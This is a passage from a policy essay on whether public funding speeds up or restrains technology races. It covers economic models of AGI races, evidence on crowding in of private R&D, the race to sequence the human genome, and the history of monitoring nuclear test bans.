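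Small grants to many companies are therefore unlikely to free any of them from competition, and in a race with a strong safety-performance trade-off they mostly increase performance. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model for many combinations of values, but did not prove them. They also hold the number of competitors fixed, so a subsidy that brought new companies into the race could do more harm than it does in the model.

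Attaching conditions to the money might help. Jensen and colleagues propose studying contracts in which a company gets cheap compute in return for committing to a certain level of safety. Gan does not model subsidies, but in his model of three companies, requiring each to use 25 percent of its compute for safety instead of 5 percent would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. Part of the benefit would be lost because the companies would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving none for customers. A safety requirement would work better with a limit on capability research, but companies would probably want a much larger subsidy to accept that limit.

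### The number of competitors and their resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which the effect of extra resources depends on how many companies are racing. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. Dividing the same total resources among more companies shifts the balance toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

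Gan gets a similar result with a different setup, in which each new company brings its own compute. As the number of companies grows from two to three to four, the share of compute each devotes to capability research rises from 11 to 50 to 95 percent, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent.

The effect of an extra competitor on recklessness depends on the details of the contest, even among models by the same economist. Before co-writing the AGI model, Polborn (2025) studied a contest where all players end up equally reckless even if they value the prize differently. The important condition in that contest is having at least two players, and additional players make everyone less reckless.

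Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size below which companies expect to gain from the arrival of AGI, and above which they expect to lose but race anyway.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that AGI is worth 60 to the company that builds it, that it has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that every company, including any that has left the race, loses 50 in a catastrophe. With two equal companies, each expects 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 50, a gain of 6. With five, each expects 0.7 × 12 − 0.3 × 50, a loss of 6.6. But if one of the five leaves and the others carry on as before, it does worse than by staying. It expects to lose 15, because it gives up its chance at the prize and still bears the danger. The critical size in this example lies between two and three companies.

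*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", where companies rush to deploy AGI even though they expect to lose money by doing so. The paper assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. It finds that sharing the prize weakens the incentive to deploy first, and that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every company extra resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on AGI's safety reverses at the critical size. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, that companies in a small market may use extra resources for safety as well as capability. She suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

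The reversal probably comes from how companies feel about waiting for AGI. Companies that expect to gain from it hurry partly because they want it soon. If they are richer, they will get it soon anyway, so they can put a larger share of their resources into safety. Companies that expect to lose from AGI each have some reason to hold back and delay it, but that reason weakens when everyone is richer, because one company's restraint then causes less delay.

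This condition differs from the one in Jensen and colleagues' model, where the effect of cheaper compute depends on the technology rather than the number of companies racing. A government would need to know about both. The critical size is particularly hard to determine because it depends on what companies privately expect from AGI. According to UChicago Harris, the model helps to explain why some AI leaders warn about the risks while investing billions in development. That behaviour would fit a market above the critical size, but it would also fit one where each leader thinks their own company is the safest one to build AGI.

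Subsidies below the critical size lower the chance of catastrophe when AGI arrives, but they also make AGI arrive sooner, which leaves less time for outside safety research and new laws.

### A cautious public entrant

A public entrant is a government-run or government-funded project that develops the contested technology itself. Jensen and colleagues warn about subsidising careful competitors that want to win, but note that a competitor that cares only about safety would be different. A public project might come close to being such a competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry can make society better off in some environments. UChicago Harris explains that the project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

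The effect of adding a safer project to a race depends on who can cause a disaster. Suppose that three companies each have a 20 percent chance of causing one, and that a public project with a 5 percent chance joins them and wins the race 10 percent of the time. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the total risk falls from 20 to 18.5 percent, because the public project sometimes wins in place of a more dangerous company. If every project can cause one independently, the total risk rises from 49 to 51 percent, because a fourth project can now go wrong.

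In the second case, the public project reduces the risk only if it makes the companies more careful. A small cut in each company's risk, from 20 to 18.6 percent, would cancel the risk that the project adds, but the companies might not change at all.

In the closest case that Gan works out, one of his three racing companies slows down. If it adopts the pace that would be best for all three together, its rivals cut their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three companies. Most of the reduction comes from the slower company itself being less dangerous, since the chance would still have fallen to about 61 percent if its rivals had not reacted.

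The rivals' reaction could also go the other way. When one company slows down, each of the others becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But each extra month of lead may now increase their chance of winning by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a company is worth without it, where *N* is the number of companies. The threshold is three times with three companies and eight times with four, so one company's restraint is less likely to slow its rivals when there are more of them.

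A new public project would have even less effect through this channel. When a company drops back, its rivals become more likely to win, but a project that starts from nothing and stays slow doesn't change their chances. The project might instead give companies less reason to hurry because they would fear losing to a careful project less than losing to a careless one. But they will only take this into account if the public project has a chance of winning.

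A slow public project is safe but easy to ignore, and one that keeps up with the leaders has to make the same compromises they do, unless it has far more resources. Cautious public entry is therefore most promising where a government can pay for both speed and safety, where only the winner's system is dangerous, or where the project can replace an existing competitor instead of adding one. UChicago Harris mentions that Switzerland is advancing a similar model. Switzerland, given its size, would find it hard to outspend the largest AI companies, so its project would have to influence them in another way, such as by showing that safer methods work.

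Companies would also need to believe that the public project is cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company's credible commitment to slower, safer development can slow its competitors. Fudenberg and Koh show that rivals may not reciprocate restraint they cannot see or do not trust. A secret government programme would therefore be poorly placed to persuade companies to slow down.

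### Whether a public project would stay cautious

A government has good reasons to be more careful than a company. A company bears only part of the harm its AI does to others, while a government is responsible for the safety of its whole population. A government also does not need to win customers. These reasons for caution may be strong in a race between domestic companies.

They are weaker when the rival is another country. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an official who must choose between certain defeat and a reckless project that is certain to win should accept any risk of disaster below the enmity *e*. An official who thinks a foreign victory would be 30 percent worse than winning should therefore accept a risk of up to 30 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind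 a rival seemed unacceptable.

Officials can also be wrong about whether they are behind. *Are you really in a race?* argues that well-meaning people pushed for the Manhattan Project and the American missile programme of the late 1950s because they wrongly thought they were in an existential race. These are only two cases, and both programmes were military from the start, so a civilian AI project might behave differently. But they show that public ownership and well-meaning staff are not enough to keep a project cautious.

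A public project may also change what foreign governments do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If a foreign government mistakes a cautious project for an attempt to win, it may start racing in response, and that pressure can later make the project abandon its caution. A model by RAND, a US policy research organisation, suggests that incentives in international competition will continue to favour acceleration.

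A charter could make it harder for a public laboratory to abandon caution, much as CERN's convention rules out military work. But a government can usually change its own laboratory's rules more easily than a treaty like CERN's, and it is most likely to do so when a rival seems to be pulling ahead. A public entrant is therefore least likely to stay cautious in the closest international races, where its caution would matter most.

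### Testing, and learning from rivals' releases

In the models so far, a competitor's speed depends on how much it invests. Companies also decide when to release their systems, and they can learn from each other's releases. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can either release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. Releasing a system shows everyone whether it is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it is dangerous. Whoever releases first gets a larger share of the market.

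Competition can then lead companies to release too early, to gain market share, or too late, because each hopes the other will take the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe. As the probability that a system is unsafe rises, the companies go from releasing earlier than would maximise their joint profits to releasing later. When that probability is high enough, neither releases early, and competition no longer makes a difference.

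This complicates the case for public support. A government might fund better private testing to help companies learn more while they wait, but Choi and colleagues find that more accurate tests do not steadily reduce premature release. A public project that supplied every company with the same base model could save them work but also make them hastier. Similar systems are more likely to be safe or unsafe together, and a head start is worth most against a rival that will also have a safe product to sell, so similarity strengthens the incentive to release first.

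A cautious public entrant could also help by running trials that all companies learn from. Private companies may run too few such trials because their rivals share the benefit. But this argument applies only to harms that stop when someone withdraws the system, such as unreliable advice. If an AI system has escaped human control, it may be impossible to withdraw, and a public trial would be as dangerous as a private one.

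Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take companies' resources as given, as does Gan, so their models also leave out much of the economics of public money. A company that receives free compute may spend less of its own money, or may attract investors who would otherwise have stayed away. A public subsidy can therefore add much less or much more to a race than it costs.

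## Does public research replace private effort or draw more of it in?

When a government spends another $100 million on research, the country's total research spending may rise by less than $100 million or by more. Economists call it crowding out when companies respond by spending less of their own money, and crowding in when they spend more.

Public research can lead companies to spend less on their own for several reasons. The government may pay for work they would have done anyway, and a shared project, such as the SEMATECH consortium of American chip makers, may save them from duplicating each other's work. Public laboratories also compete with companies for scientists, who take years to train. If the number of scientists is fixed, extra money raises their salaries without producing more research. This effect could be large, because labour accounts for about 54 percent of US government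 spending on nondefence research and development (R&D), according to *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, a Congressional Budget Office working paper by Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026). Public research can also help new companies enter a market, and existing ones may then expect to earn less from their own research.

But public research can also make private research more profitable. Companies may learn from published findings which projects are worth trying, and they can hire people trained in university laboratories. The drug company Novartis, for example, used decades of government-funded research on gene mutation and cell signalling to develop Gleevec, a leukaemia drug. Public money is less likely to directly replace private effort when it pays for work that companies would not do themselves. Campbell and colleagues report that from 2010 to 2023, universities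 received 37 percent of US federal money for nondefence R&D and businesses 15 percent.

### Separating cause from coincidence

Governments spend more on promising fields, much as they do on races, and companies also spend more on promising fields. After Gleevec succeeded, for example, both had reason to spend more on cell signalling in cancer. To isolate the effect of public spending, economists look for changes in it that had little to do with a field's prospects, and then check what companies did.

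Defence budgets are useful for studying this question because they depend heavily on wars and foreign threats. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, studied industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as well as individual French companies. They predicted how much defence R&D money each industry would receive from the size of the national defence R&D budget and the industry's usual share of it. When a foreign crisis pushes up the budget, aerospace gets much more of the new money than food processing, regardless of either industry's commercial prospects.

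"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded R&D led, on average, to 5 to 6 percent more privately funded R&D. Companies also employed more researchers, so the extra money did not just raise salaries.

The effect in dollars depends on how much the government and companies were each spending on research beforehand. In an industry where the government spends $100 million and companies spend $400 million, another $10 million of public money would bring in $20 to $24 million from companies. If the government spends $400 million and companies spend $100 million, another $40 million of public money would bring in only $5 to $6 million.

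Moretti and colleagues also found that more government-funded R&D in one country raised private R&D in the same industry in other countries. Foreign companies may have learned from the new research, or they may have spent more because they feared losing to a subsidised competitor. Only the second would be racing pressure, and the overall estimate does not separate the two. Many OECD members are military allies, so the result is weak evidence about how hostile countries respond to each other's research.

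### Health research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of medical research, has rules that create something close to a lottery:

1. A committee of scientists in one field, such as cell signalling, ranks applications that concern many different diseases.
2. Each institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, collects the applications on its own disease from all the committees.
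3. The institute funds them in order of their ranks until its money runs out.

Near the cutoff, an application's success depends partly on which other applications its committee happens to judge. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) looked at the 25 applications on either side of each cutoff. If a research area had six applications in this range, they expected three to get funding, so a fourth grant counted as a windfall. The average grant was worth about $1.6 million. After adjusting for the applications' scores, they used these windfalls to estimate the effect of extra money.

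To test whether NIH money replaces company money, Azoulay and colleagues counted all private patents that built on research similar to the NIH's, whoever had paid for it. If NIH money only replaced company money, this total would not change. They found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area produced 2.7 more private patents. Counting only the patents that cite NIH-funded research would not have revealed crowding out, because companies might have done the same research themselves.

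This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 5.3. A simpler comparison that does not use the windfalls gives 3.2 patents with a much smaller margin of error, but it is more vulnerable to bias because public money may go to promising research. Together, the results are good evidence that NIH funding does not merely replace private work, but they do not show that companies spent more. Azoulay and colleagues point out that companies could produce more patents on smaller budgets if public research helped them choose better projects.

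Half of the additional patents concerned diseases other than the one the NIH institute was funding research on. A government that funds research for one purpose may therefore speed up work that serves quite different purposes.

### Which companies respond

Established companies do more than three quarters of American business R&D, and public science affects them less favourably. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, measures this using changes in federal research budgets caused by the party politics of congressional subcommittees. It found that new university knowledge by itself had little effect on these companies' R&D. Hiring university-trained PhD scientists helped the companies innovate, but university inventions led them to do less research of their own, perhaps because start-ups used the inventions to compete with them.

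This is compatible with the NIH results. Drug companies probably rely on published science more than most companies do, and Azoulay and colleagues' count also includes patents that came from hiring NIH-trained scientists. But it means the same public programme can add competitors to a race while existing ones cut back their research. Total private spending would not show either change.

### Wartime contracts and their long aftermath

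During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed over 2,200 contracts with companies and universities. It spent about $7.4 billion at recent prices, more than doubling the government's previous spending on science. Gross and Sampat (2023) found in *America, Jump-Started* that this spending helped create clusters of high-technology industry, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s.

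*World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version, reports that patenting in the counties and technologies that got the most money surged during the war, fell back to its pre-war level afterwards and then grew for decades. By 1970, US patenting in the technologies that OSRD had supported most was over 50 percent higher than in Britain and France. In communications and electronics manufacturing, a doubling of OSRD patents in the 1940s was associated with 60 to 65 percent more employment in the 1970s.

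OSRD's contracts can't explain all of this growth. Most of it happened in counties already patenting heavily in the same technologies before the war. The Cold War also kept military money flowing to many of these places, while Britain and France were recovering from the war. In a separate paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn against generalising too far from the wartime experience. Still, the later growth suggests that a temporary research programme can speed up a technology's development long after the government closes the programme.

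### Recent evidence on pace

The best recent studies look at whole economies. In *A Narrative Analysis of Federal Appropriations for Research and Development*, Fieldhouse and Mertens compiled the R&D budgets of five US agencies from 1947 to 2019. They used the historical record to identify changes that politicians made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. Their evidence suggests that nondefence R&D strongly affects private productivity. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* estimates that fully funding the research increases Congress authorised in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act would raise US productivity by 0.2 to 0.4 percent after seven years or more.

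In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 69 other economies and found that a rise in US research funding equal to 1 percent of the accumulated federal R&D stock raised foreign productivity by about 1 percent after 12 years. This effect is remarkably large and worth testing with other data. The gain came mainly from nondefence research and was concentrated outside the OECD, which suggests that open science helps lagging countries catch up. De Souza and colleagues estimate that the United States gets only about half of the productivity benefit of its own nondefence research.

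Patent data also point to crowding in. *Public Money, Private Innovation* (2025), a Naked Capitalism column by economists about their own research, reports that patents funded by the US government but owned by private organisations drew in private R&D. According to the column, these made up 2 percent of all patents but accounted for about 20 percent of medium-term fluctuations in productivity and economic growth. The 20 percent is a share of the variation around the trend, not of growth itself.

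Most of these effects are slow. Within ten years, only 20 percent of the NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had led to research cited by a patent, although later grants did so faster. Defence contracts may affect the companies that receive them sooner. But in its first few years, a large public programme will mostly hire existing scientists, so crowding out is most likely then. If a race will be over in three years, long-run estimates of crowding in are a poor guide to how the programme will affect the race's pace.

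These studies are an even poorer guide to safety effort, because they measure spending, patents, jobs and productivity. A company that does more research after a public grant may use it to make its products safer or to release them sooner. Results from health research also may not carry over to safety research. NIH findings attract private work partly because companies can patent what they add, but a company that improves on a free safety test may earn nothing extra. It might instead drop its own tests, a form of risk compensation. Training people looks more promising, since companies respond to a supply of new PhD scientists and could hire them to work on safety.

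### The race to sequence the human genome

In the race to sequence the human genome, public research drew in private effort. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a public effort to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA by 2005. Its main funders were NIH, the US Department of Energy and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. The plan was to map large pieces of the genome first and then sequence them to a nearly perfect standard.

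In February 1996, the heads of the Human Genome Project's largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to put new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. US policy had previously allowed them six months. Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace the idea to biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans* and had already tried such sharing in their own large projects. The rules' stated aim was to encourage research, and they may also have been meant to discourage gene patenting.

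The rules had some force because the funders of over 90 percent of the early sequencing supported them. When Germany and Japan did not formally adopt them, American project leaders warned that laboratories that broke the rules would have to leave the consortium. Laboratories kept following the rules even though nobody fully enforced them.

In May 1998, the scientist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines launched Celera, a company that planned to sequence the whole genome within three years, about four years ahead of the public project. Celera would skip the mapping stage, break the entire genome into small random fragments and use computers to put them back together. It hoped to make money by selling access to its data, patenting genes and doing its own medical research.

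The public project responded by moving its deadline from 2005 to 2003. It then decided to produce a rough draft first, so that most of the genome would be in the public domain as soon as possible, and began large-scale sequencing in mid-1999. Many observers attributed the change to Celera. Celera also did less sequencing than it had planned, because it could download the public project's data and combine them with its own.

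The two sides discussed working together but could not agree on how far Celera could restrict use of the combined data. On 26 June 2000, they announced their drafts together at the White House, where Venter appeared with President Bill Clinton and Francis Collins, who led the NIH side of the public project. Neither draft was complete, and the papers describing them did not come out until February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing. The public project continued and declared its work complete in April 2003, although some stretches of DNA were too repetitive to read with the technology of the time and were not sequenced until 2022.

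### How open release changed the contest

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, shows that only 1,682 of 27,882 known genes, or 6 percent, were ever available from Celera alone. The public project had resequenced all 1,682 by 2003, as everybody knew in advance it would.

Drug companies still paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, according to press reports from the time. Venter said they "didn't want to wait for it". A lead of at most two years was therefore worth a lot of money, and it would surely have been worth much more if the public project had kept its data private or stopped in 2001.

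Reducing the prize did not keep out Celera, which entered more than two years after the Bermuda meeting. The company may have hoped for patents that would last much longer than its lead, although the patent office rejected most of its applications. Open release also made entry cheaper by giving Celera data it would otherwise have had to produce.

Open release did not slow this contest either, although publication by every competitor does slow the contest in Gan's model. Only the public project released its data at once, which helped Celera keep up. The rules also gave the public scientists a new reason to hurry, because Celera could not restrict any gene that they published first. They cared who finished first largely because of what the winner might do with the result.

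In the genome race, crowding in went both ways. Public data and publicly trained scientists, including Venter, who had worked at NIH, helped a private competitor enter. The public project then sped up in response.

### What Celera's restrictions did to later research

Anyone could look at Celera's data for free, and academics could use them for non-commercial research. Companies that wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Williams examined whether these restrictions held back research on the genes they covered.

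By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others. If the Celera genes had matched the others on both measures, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The public project had prioritized medically important genes, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less interesting on average. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001, the gaps shrank to between 20 and 30 percent of the average for all genes.

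She then followed the same genes over time. While only Celera had a gene, scientists published 0.11 fewer papers on it per year, a drop of about 45 percent relative to the average. They were also 8.3 percentage points less likely to know of any link between the gene and a human trait.

A third comparison used only Celera's genes. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and how promising a gene had looked beforehand did not predict the year it was resequenced. The number of new papers per gene soon became similar in both groups, but less was still known about the genes that became free in 2003. The data are consistent with each extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year of research.

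Such a lasting effect is surprising because the restrictions were brief and allowed free academic use. Williams thinks the cost of negotiating licences partly explains it. A company that would have to negotiate a licence after developing a test may decide not to start, because it would have already spent the money and would be in a weak bargaining position. Celera's patent applications made the problem worse, since nobody could be sure in 2001 that its control would end in 2003.

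### Whether the competition was worth it

The main argument for the competition is that it made the genome available sooner. The public project finished two years before its original deadline, and most of the sequence was public by 2001. But Celera may not deserve all the credit, because faster sequencing machines came on the market in the late 1990s and the public laboratories would have bought them anyway.

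Others worried that haste would lower quality. The public project did give up its plan to go straight to a nearly perfect sequence, and both drafts had many gaps. But the drop in quality was temporary because the public project had the money and the obligation to finish the sequence. Celera had neither, and it stopped at a draft. A race between two companies like Celera might have left the genome incomplete for years. The public project could also fix its errors after the race, which is not always possible with more dangerous technologies.

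We can roughly compare the gain in speed with the harm from Celera's restrictions. Celera alone had 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two, a total of 2,317 gene-years, or about one month for each of the 27,882 genes. If the competition made the average gene public more than a month earlier, it did more good than the restrictions did harm, even if the restrictions had stopped all research on the genes they covered. This comparison treats every gene as equally valuable and leaves out the cost of sequencing the genome twice. It is also a little unfair to Celera, because without the company nobody would have had those 1,682 genes in 2001.

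Williams does not try to settle whether Celera's entry was good overall. She suggests that, once the company had entered, paying it a lump sum might have been better than letting it restrict its data. A government could have bought Celera's rights in 2001 and released the genes at once, which would have kept the benefit of the faster race and avoided the loss of later research.

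## Did the nuclear weapons laboratories prolong the arms race or restrain it?

Like the public genome project, the American nuclear weapons laboratories were government funded, but they worked on a far more dangerous technology. For decades, their leaders argued that the United States had to keep testing nuclear weapons, while some of their scientists built instruments that could detect other countries' tests.

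Designers used nuclear tests to find out whether a new kind of warhead worked. A test ban would therefore have slowed the development of new weapons on both sides, although each could still have made more copies of the old ones. But neither side wanted to stop testing for long without knowing whether the other had stopped too. Restraint depended on being able to see what a rival was doing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms.

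### The Conference of Experts

The first argument for banning nuclear tests was radioactive fallout. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. On 31 March 1958, shortly after a large series of its own tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. President Dwight Eisenhower called the offer a "gimmick" but proposed that scientists from both sides study whether a ban could be monitored.

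The scientists met in Geneva that July and August for what became known as the Conference of Experts. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the experts saw few problems with detecting explosions in the air or at sea, which release debris or sound waves that instruments can easily pick up. A deep underground explosion can be detected only by its seismic waves, and about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as those from a small nuclear test. The experts had data from just one contained underground explosion, an American test in 1957 with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT).

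The only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station, whereas an earthquake pulls it down at some of them. Telling them apart required clear signals at several stations, and catching smaller explosions required more stations.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two young American physicists, one of them from the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, calculated that identifying 90 percent of events as small as one kiloton would take about 650. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. The Soviet side expected this to leave 20 unidentified events a year, and the American side expected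 100.

The conference did not settle who would decide whether inspectors should visit the site of a suspicious event. Western delegates wanted an inspection after every such event. The Soviet Union wanted a commission to consider each case, with a veto for every member. The Soviet and American governments also disagreed about why their scientists had met. The Soviets thought that a ban would follow, while the Americans thought they were still finding out whether one was feasible.

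### The setbacks of 1959

Treaty negotiations began in October 1958, and all three countries soon stopped testing. Just before that, the United States had set off eight more underground explosions in Nevada, two of which gave useful seismic data. In January 1959, the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva network would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, instead of five.

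Carl Romney, a seismologist working for the US Air Force, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look just like five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet Union, which later offered three inspections a year, was never going to allow hundreds. By the early 1970s, it was apparent that the correct number for the two countries was about zero. Richards and Zavales compare the estimates behind Romney's testimony with later ones:

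| | Romney's estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more each year | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude that a dense network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Yield of an underground explosion of magnitude 4.75 | 19 kilotons | 10 kilotons in Nevada, 2.5 at the main Soviet site |

All three errors made a ban look harder to verify. In the last one, American experts estimated the magnitude *m* of an explosion from its yield *Y* in kilotons as

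*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*.

At what became the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, later measurements gave *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*. The rock there carries seismic waves better, so explosions look bigger.

This mistake affected a United States proposal in February 1960 to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, though it also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and did not agree to a fixed number of inspections. The deal was better for the United States than its own experts realised. American officials thought the threshold would let the Soviet Union test up to about 20 kilotons, but at the main Soviet site the limit would have been about 2.5 kilotons, a quarter of what the United States could have tested in Nevada.

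Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, worsened the outlook by describing a way to cheat. An explosion in close contact with rock crushes it and sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the walls spring back instead of breaking, and the waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that this method, called cavity decoupling, could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300, making a 300-kiloton explosion look like a one-kiloton explosion.

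Scientists argued about the size of the effect for decades. Within weeks of Latter's calculation, a government panel estimated a factor of about ten, while Romney was still telling Congress in 1963 that it was 200. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, in which the largest recorded reduction is a factor of 70, in salt, and the expected reduction in hard rock is a factor of 20 to 40. The engineering also proved difficult. In 1962, the United States planned to dig a cavity for a 100-ton explosion, one three-thousandth the size of Latter's example, for $3.2 million. By 1965, it had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity.

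Latter had exaggerated a real problem. Soviet scientists conceded that his theory was valid, and small British experiments with TNT supported it. Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a ban, presented it in Geneva alongside him and recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned". They asked why a country serious about an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it. The Americans could reply that they needed to know how a ban might fail before relying on it, but this research probably made the Soviet side trust them less.

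### Project Vela

Eisenhower's science adviser appointed a panel under Lloyd Berkner in response to the bad news. In March 1959, the panel reported that monitoring could be much better. Each station could use 100 seismometers instead of ten, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones could identify 98 percent of one-kiloton events. The United States had been spending about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. The panel recommended about $18 million, plus $12 million a year for two years of experimental explosions. The government funded the seismology.

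The Defense Department gave the work to DARPA, then called ARPA, which ran it as Project Vela. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the government spent $202 million on seismology for the project before 1970. The money helped pay for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, most outside the United States. The network also gave geologists important evidence for plate tectonics. DARPA's *Vela* adds that the agency funded research in other countries and ran international workshops.

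Vela used satellites to detect explosions in the atmosphere and in space, and the weapons laboratories did much of the work on them. Los Alamos developed the first sensors, and Sandia, which designs the electronics of American warheads, processed the data. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Looking back*, the United States launched the first of 12 satellites in 1963, and they kept sending data until 1984.

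The seismic research soon affected the negotiations. Earlier estimates of Soviet earthquakes relied on records from 1932 and 1936. With better data, seismologists lowered their estimate of shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to 40. They also found that seismometers were five to ten times as sensitive in deep boreholes. By August 1962, American officials expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events of that size in the Soviet Union each year.

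In 1961, the United States asked for 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963, President John F. Kennedy was asking for 8 to 10 and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering two or three, which reduced the gap from 17 inspections to between five and eight. Vela probably helped narrow it, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also made both governments more eager to settle.

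Some of the new data were less encouraging. In December 1961, a three-kiloton explosion in New Mexico produced stronger signals than a five-kiloton one had in Nevada, and stations in Japan and Sweden detected it. But seismologists calculated that it was 130 kilometres underground, when its real depth was about 350 metres. Under the rules the Soviet Union had proposed, it would have counted as an earthquake.

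The direction of the first movement turned out to be a poor guide to whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake, because background noise often hides it. Seismologists made the most useful discovery in the early 1960s, too late for the talks. They noticed that explosions produce much weaker waves along the Earth's surface than earthquakes do, relative to the waves that travel through its interior. In data from Nevada that researchers analysed in 1971, the surface waves from earthquakes were on average over six times as large as those from explosions with interior waves of the same size. A later study of events of magnitude 4.5 or more found that depth and location alone were enough to show that 90 percent were not explosions, and that comparing the two kinds of wave could identify the rest.

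Soviet officials also suspected, with some reason, that the United States might use Vela to develop weapons. The project included plans for small nuclear explosions, which the Defense Department also intended to use to study the effects of weapons. The negotiators could not agree on safeguards, so the United States postponed the explosions indefinitely. Research on verification can look like part of an arms race if it uses the same equipment as weapons research.

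### What better monitoring achieved

The talks on a comprehensive ban failed in 1963, mainly over inspections. That summer the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain instead agreed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty contained no verification measures, because the three governments assumed they could detect such tests from outside each other's territory. The Vela satellites had not yet flown, so they cannot have been essential to the agreement, although they later closed a gap in monitoring space.

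According to Richards and Zavales, monitoring had reached the standard that the United States wanted in 1963 by the late 1960s. The Geneva network, which nobody built, would have been about ten times better still. If governments had lacked only better instruments, they could have banned underground tests around 1970. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the talks failed, about one a week. Fallout fell sharply, but Richards and Zavales see little sign that the treaty slowed the development of weapons.

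Those tests also provided much of the data that improved monitoring, because seismologists learned to recognise explosions by studying a great many of them. A ban on all testing in 1963 would have had to start with worse monitoring to verify it, although stations and inspections inside the Soviet Union would have partly made up for this.

Improving the instruments could not settle how much detection was enough. In 1962, a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, found that the proposed system would detect explosions of 1.5 to 3 kilotons in the kind of rock used for Nevada tests. The panel thought the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapon design below that level. Anyone who believed this had a reason to reject a ban even as seismology improved, because a smaller explosion could always go undetected. Richards and Zavales argue that governments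 kept asking technical experts to decide whether a given level of monitoring was acceptable, which was a political question.

### The laboratories as lobbyists

The United States founded Livermore in 1952 as a second weapons design laboratory, after the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence argued that Los Alamos needed competition. This gave the government more designs to choose from. It also meant that two large organisations depended on designing warheads and needed tests to show that their designs worked.

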